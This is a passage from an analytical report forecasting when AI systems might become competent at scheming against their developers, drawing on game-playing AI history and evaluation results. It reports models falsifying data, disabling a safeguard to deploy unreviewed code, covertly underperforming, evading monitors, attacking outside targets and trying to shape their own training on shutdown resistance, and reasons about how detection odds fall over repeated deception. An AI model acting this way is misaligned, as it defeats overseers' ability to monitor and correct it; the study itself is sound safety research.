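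A bigger difference between the games and real scheming is how much practice an AI can get. *RogueAI* (2026), which tests whether people can detect AI deception in conversation, lists clear win conditions as one reason social-deduction games appeal to researchers. Clear results also make the games easy to learn. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego against itself and learned the result of each one immediately. A scheming AI might get very few attempts, since one failure could lead its developers to retrain or withdraw it.

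General models may not need much practice, however. GPT-5-mini nearly doubled its win rate as a Werewolf after studying ten of its own games, although the gain did not carry over to two other games. Ordinary training might also provide some practice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies scheming, describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for results that a grader likes. As this training proceeds, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. Learning to please a grader falls far short of learning to fool an investigator, but it gives a model many chances to discover what the grader fails to notice.

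Scheming may also have to last much longer than a game. If each deceptive act has an independent chance d of being detected, the chance of getting through n acts undetected is (1 − d)<sup>n</sup>.

| Chance of detection per act | 10 acts | 100 acts | 1,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A poker player whose bluff fails loses one pot and plays the next hand. But if one detection can end a scheme, a system that deceives its overseers 99% of the time would probably be caught within 100 attempts. By this measure, competent scheming requires far more reliable deception than expert poker does.

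The calculation underestimates the chances of a schemer that needs to act only a few times and can wait for good opportunities. It also assumes that the chance of catching each act is independent of the others. A monitor that misses one falsified result may have a blind spot and miss every similar one, in which case a long scheme is hardly riskier than a short one.

To scheme competently, an AI system also needs knowledge that no board game teaches. It has to know that it is an AI, that people test and monitor it, and when they are probably doing so. In 2024 Apollo tested GPT-4o's knowledge of itself and of others with 14 tasks. According to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, the model had a moderate awareness of being an AI and reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions, but it lacked strong abilities of either kind when it had to act as an agent. Apollo concluded that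 GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

Models have since become much better at recognising tests. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 51%. Anthropic looks for such awareness inside its models as well as in what they write, and counts it only when it seems to shape a choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a rate of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, and reasonably complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

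Pim Niemeijer could look for weaknesses in Ataraxos only by playing against it. Developers can read a model's reasoning, search its internal activity, set traps and change their methods without warning, so scheming against them should be harder than winning at Stratego. However, the developers' advantage may be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, finds that models are becoming harder to oversee.

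The last difference is that everyone can see when a program beats a poker champion, but a successful schemer would leave its developers thinking that nothing had happened. AI systems could therefore become competent at scheming, the event being forecast, without anyone recording the date.

### Ability and inclination

The games show how fast AI systems' ability to deceive grew, but a system might be able to scheme without being inclined to, or be inclined to scheme but do it badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that researchers measure propensities, or inclinations, much less rigorously than abilities. It proposes a mathematical model of propensities and tests four, including risk aversion and a tendency to give opinions on unfamiliar subjects. Systems with similar abilities but different propensities differed predictably in their task performance.

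*SchemeArena* applies the same distinction to scheming. It measures inclination by recording when agents scheme of their own accord, and ability by testing whether they can scheme when given guidance on how to do it. It also checks whether reasoning about a scheme leads to action, and whether agents sometimes act on a scheme without visibly reasoning about it first. The agents work with simulated tools whose outputs GPT-4o makes up, so success doesn't establish that a scheme would work in a real company's systems.

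GPT-6 Astra shows how far ability and inclination can diverge. The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four tests of inclination from OpenAI's system card.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels in simulated research | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Speculated about contacting other AI agents during a hacking task | 43% | under 4% |
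| Seriously misbehaved in simulated coding work | 0.135% of 54,218 tasks | 0.063% of 54,218 tasks |

Some of this behaviour is misaligned without being scheming. For example, in one coding task GPT-6 Astra altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code, which would count as scheming only if it had also concealed something. Still, the improvement is too large and consistent to be luck.

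It could partly reflect better recognition of tests. Apollo says its low rates are not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected an evaluation and Apollo had only three days. The coding result is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Unspoken awareness of being tested could explain some of that difference, but probably not all.

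GPT-6 Astra was better at hiding things than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

Even a perfect forecast of when models could scheme would not predict whether any would try, which depends on how developers train them.

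### Scheming tests from 2024 to 2026

December 2024 is a natural starting date for the forecast. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company showed in 2024 that leading models were capable of scheming in controlled settings. That resembles novice play, because researchers had built the situations to make scheming possible.

Apollo and OpenAI followed this in 2025 by testing for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that they saw such behaviour in models from three companies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A covert action is only a proxy for scheming, because a model can hide something without pursuing any lasting goal.

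Anthropic's assessments of its own models have become less reassuring. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks and, separately, that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how well Claude Mythos Preview could reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. By September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating does not necessarily mean that models had become better at scheming.

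Evidence about deliberate underperformance has also changed. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but that it had no evidence yet of them trying this unprompted, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Less than a year later, *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cited an OpenAI report of GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research. The institute found no unprompted sabotage of such research in its own tests of that model, so the behaviour may be rare or depend on the situation.

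N8 Programs calls such cases "sparks of scheming". On this view, current models show parts of the reasoning, motives and behaviour that scheming requires, but don't combine them coherently. The motives are also odd. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reasoned that its training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown, because of the danger from AI. A model that covertly tries to influence its own training for good reasons is still hiding something from its developers, but it doesn't yet have the lasting hostile goal that people usually imagine in a schemer.

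The institute's supply-chain tests show how much the result can depend on the instructions. In simulated hacking exercises whose instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often suspected it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

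### An illustrative forecast

The simplest forecast takes the time AI needed to improve at one of these games and adds it to a starting date. The last stage, from losing to strong players to beating them, took roughly two years in no-limit poker and Stratego, and up to three in Diplomacy. The whole progression from novice to expert took eleven years in limit poker and, by the shorter of two estimates, eighteen in Stratego.

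| Starting date | 2 years | 3 years | 11 years | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | March 2025 | March 2026 | March 2034 | March 2041 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2035 | December 2042 |
| 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 2037 | 2044 |

Novice scheming could have begun with GPT-4 in March 2023, if misleading a burglar in a test question counts. If a novice must deceive its overseers without being prompted, there is a case for starting in 2026 instead, because the UK AI Security Institute had found no spontaneous underperformance by the end of 2025. Using the later start makes every projected date about three years later.

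Two dates in the first row have already passed without anyone demonstrating competent scheming. This is only weak evidence against combining such an early start with such a short gap, because competent scheming might go unnoticed.

The choice between the last stretch and the whole range matters more, moving the dates by 8 to 16 years. In the games, the last stretch began when a program lost to strong human players in a real match. Nobody ran a comparable match in December 2024 between a model and a team of investigators free to use any method. Using the two short gaps therefore means assuming that models were already fairly close to expert level, while using the longer gaps means assuming that they were beginners.

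Changing the finishing threshold has a similar effect. If a model only has to hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor when told to, GPT-6 Astra met the standard in September 2026, 21 months after the December 2024 tests. If a schemer has to be as hard to exploit as Cepheus was in limit poker, the gap is 18 years instead of 11, which moves the date from 2035 to 2042.

Developers face the same problem when they set safety thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that Phuong and colleagues tested in 2025. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, explains that tracked levels mark a risk of significant harm and are below the critical levels, which mark a risk of severe harm. A model should reach the tracked level first, and the critical level could come years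 later, so a forecast is ambiguous if it doesn't name its threshold.

All of the finished cases involved specialised programs, while a schemer would probably be a general model. General models have improved at poker faster than specialised programs did. If a general model released by October 2026 could already beat specialists, the crossing time was at most about three and a half years from GPT-4. The same gap for scheming would put competent scheming no later than mid-2028. If no general model could, poker provides no upper limit. General models also learned from a large body of human advice about poker, and it is unclear how much equally useful advice exists on deceiving an AI company.

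Including the unfinished cases gives a longer and vaguer forecast. The previous section estimated an average gap of about 19 years from four finishes in 77 years of attempts, assuming the same chance of finishing every year. Under that assumption, the chance of finishing within t years is

1 − e<sup>−t/19</sup>.

Starting from December 2024, this gives a 10% chance of competent scheming by December 2026, 15% by December 2027, 44% by December 2035 and 61% by December 2042.

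Those percentages are imprecise because they are based on only four finishes. A standard 95% interval for the true average gap runs from about 7.5 to 71 years, so the chance by December 2027 could be from 4% to 33%, and by December 2035 from 14% to 77%. Even these ranges rest on the assumptions that the games are independent, although they shared methods and researchers, and that scheming resembles the games.

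The full range of dates is therefore a better answer than any single date within it. The game results don't rule out competent scheming within a year or so, but they don't make it likely either. Choosing a single date, such as December 2027 or December 2042, requires assumptions that the games can't settle about what counts as a novice schemer, what counts as a competent one, and whether today's models are beginners or near-experts.

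### The cases for a short gap and a long one

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues for expecting little time. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) mainly argues that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than developers are learning to align them. In a task to speed up a small model's training code, Claude achieved a threefold improvement in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. Claude also leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, future systems may move from weak to strong performance in less time than past ones did.

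These figures show rapid progress at tasks with quick, reliable feedback, such as making a program run faster. Such tasks are closer to Stratego than to deceiving a suspicious person, so the figures are only indirect evidence about scheming. The results on hiding reasoning from monitors are more relevant, and they also suggest a short gap, at least for deception within a single task.

The period when models scheme clumsily enough to be noticed could also be short if scheming persists only in models good enough to get away with it, as one of the forum posts in the first section predicted. The right comparison would then be the last stretch of progress in the games, although the underlying skill might have taken much longer to develop.

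The best argument for a long gap starts from Ben Goertzel's point that lies quickly become hard to maintain. A poker bluff is over in minutes, but a schemer would have to keep its story consistent across many conversations, and perhaps with several copies of itself, while its developers retrained it and looked for contradictions. The games offer some support for this argument. Programs mastered the tactics of Diplomacy in 2022, but four years later nobody has shown that a program can match experts at lying in conversation, which is the part of the game most like scheming.

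Researchers working on the games also spent most of those years looking for a method that worked, and they were openly trying to build a winner. Developers, by contrast, are trying to prevent scheming, and GPT-6 Astra's much lower rate of falsifying data suggests that their training can reduce a model's inclination to scheme. This contrast is weaker for the ability to scheme, because a model can get better at planning, secrecy and reasoning about other people without anyone intending to build a schemer.

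The evidence favours a short gap for ability within a single task, since models can already evade some monitors when told to. There is hardly any evidence about schemes that last months against people who keep changing their methods, and a gap of a decade or more remains plausible for those.

Better evidence is more likely to come from studying training directly than from more games. Apollo Research explains in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it has made tests of current models its second priority because they cannot show what the next generation will do. It now mainly studies how trends such as longer reinforcement-learning tasks shape a model's behaviour. In November, it announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' controls during training, testing and internal use.
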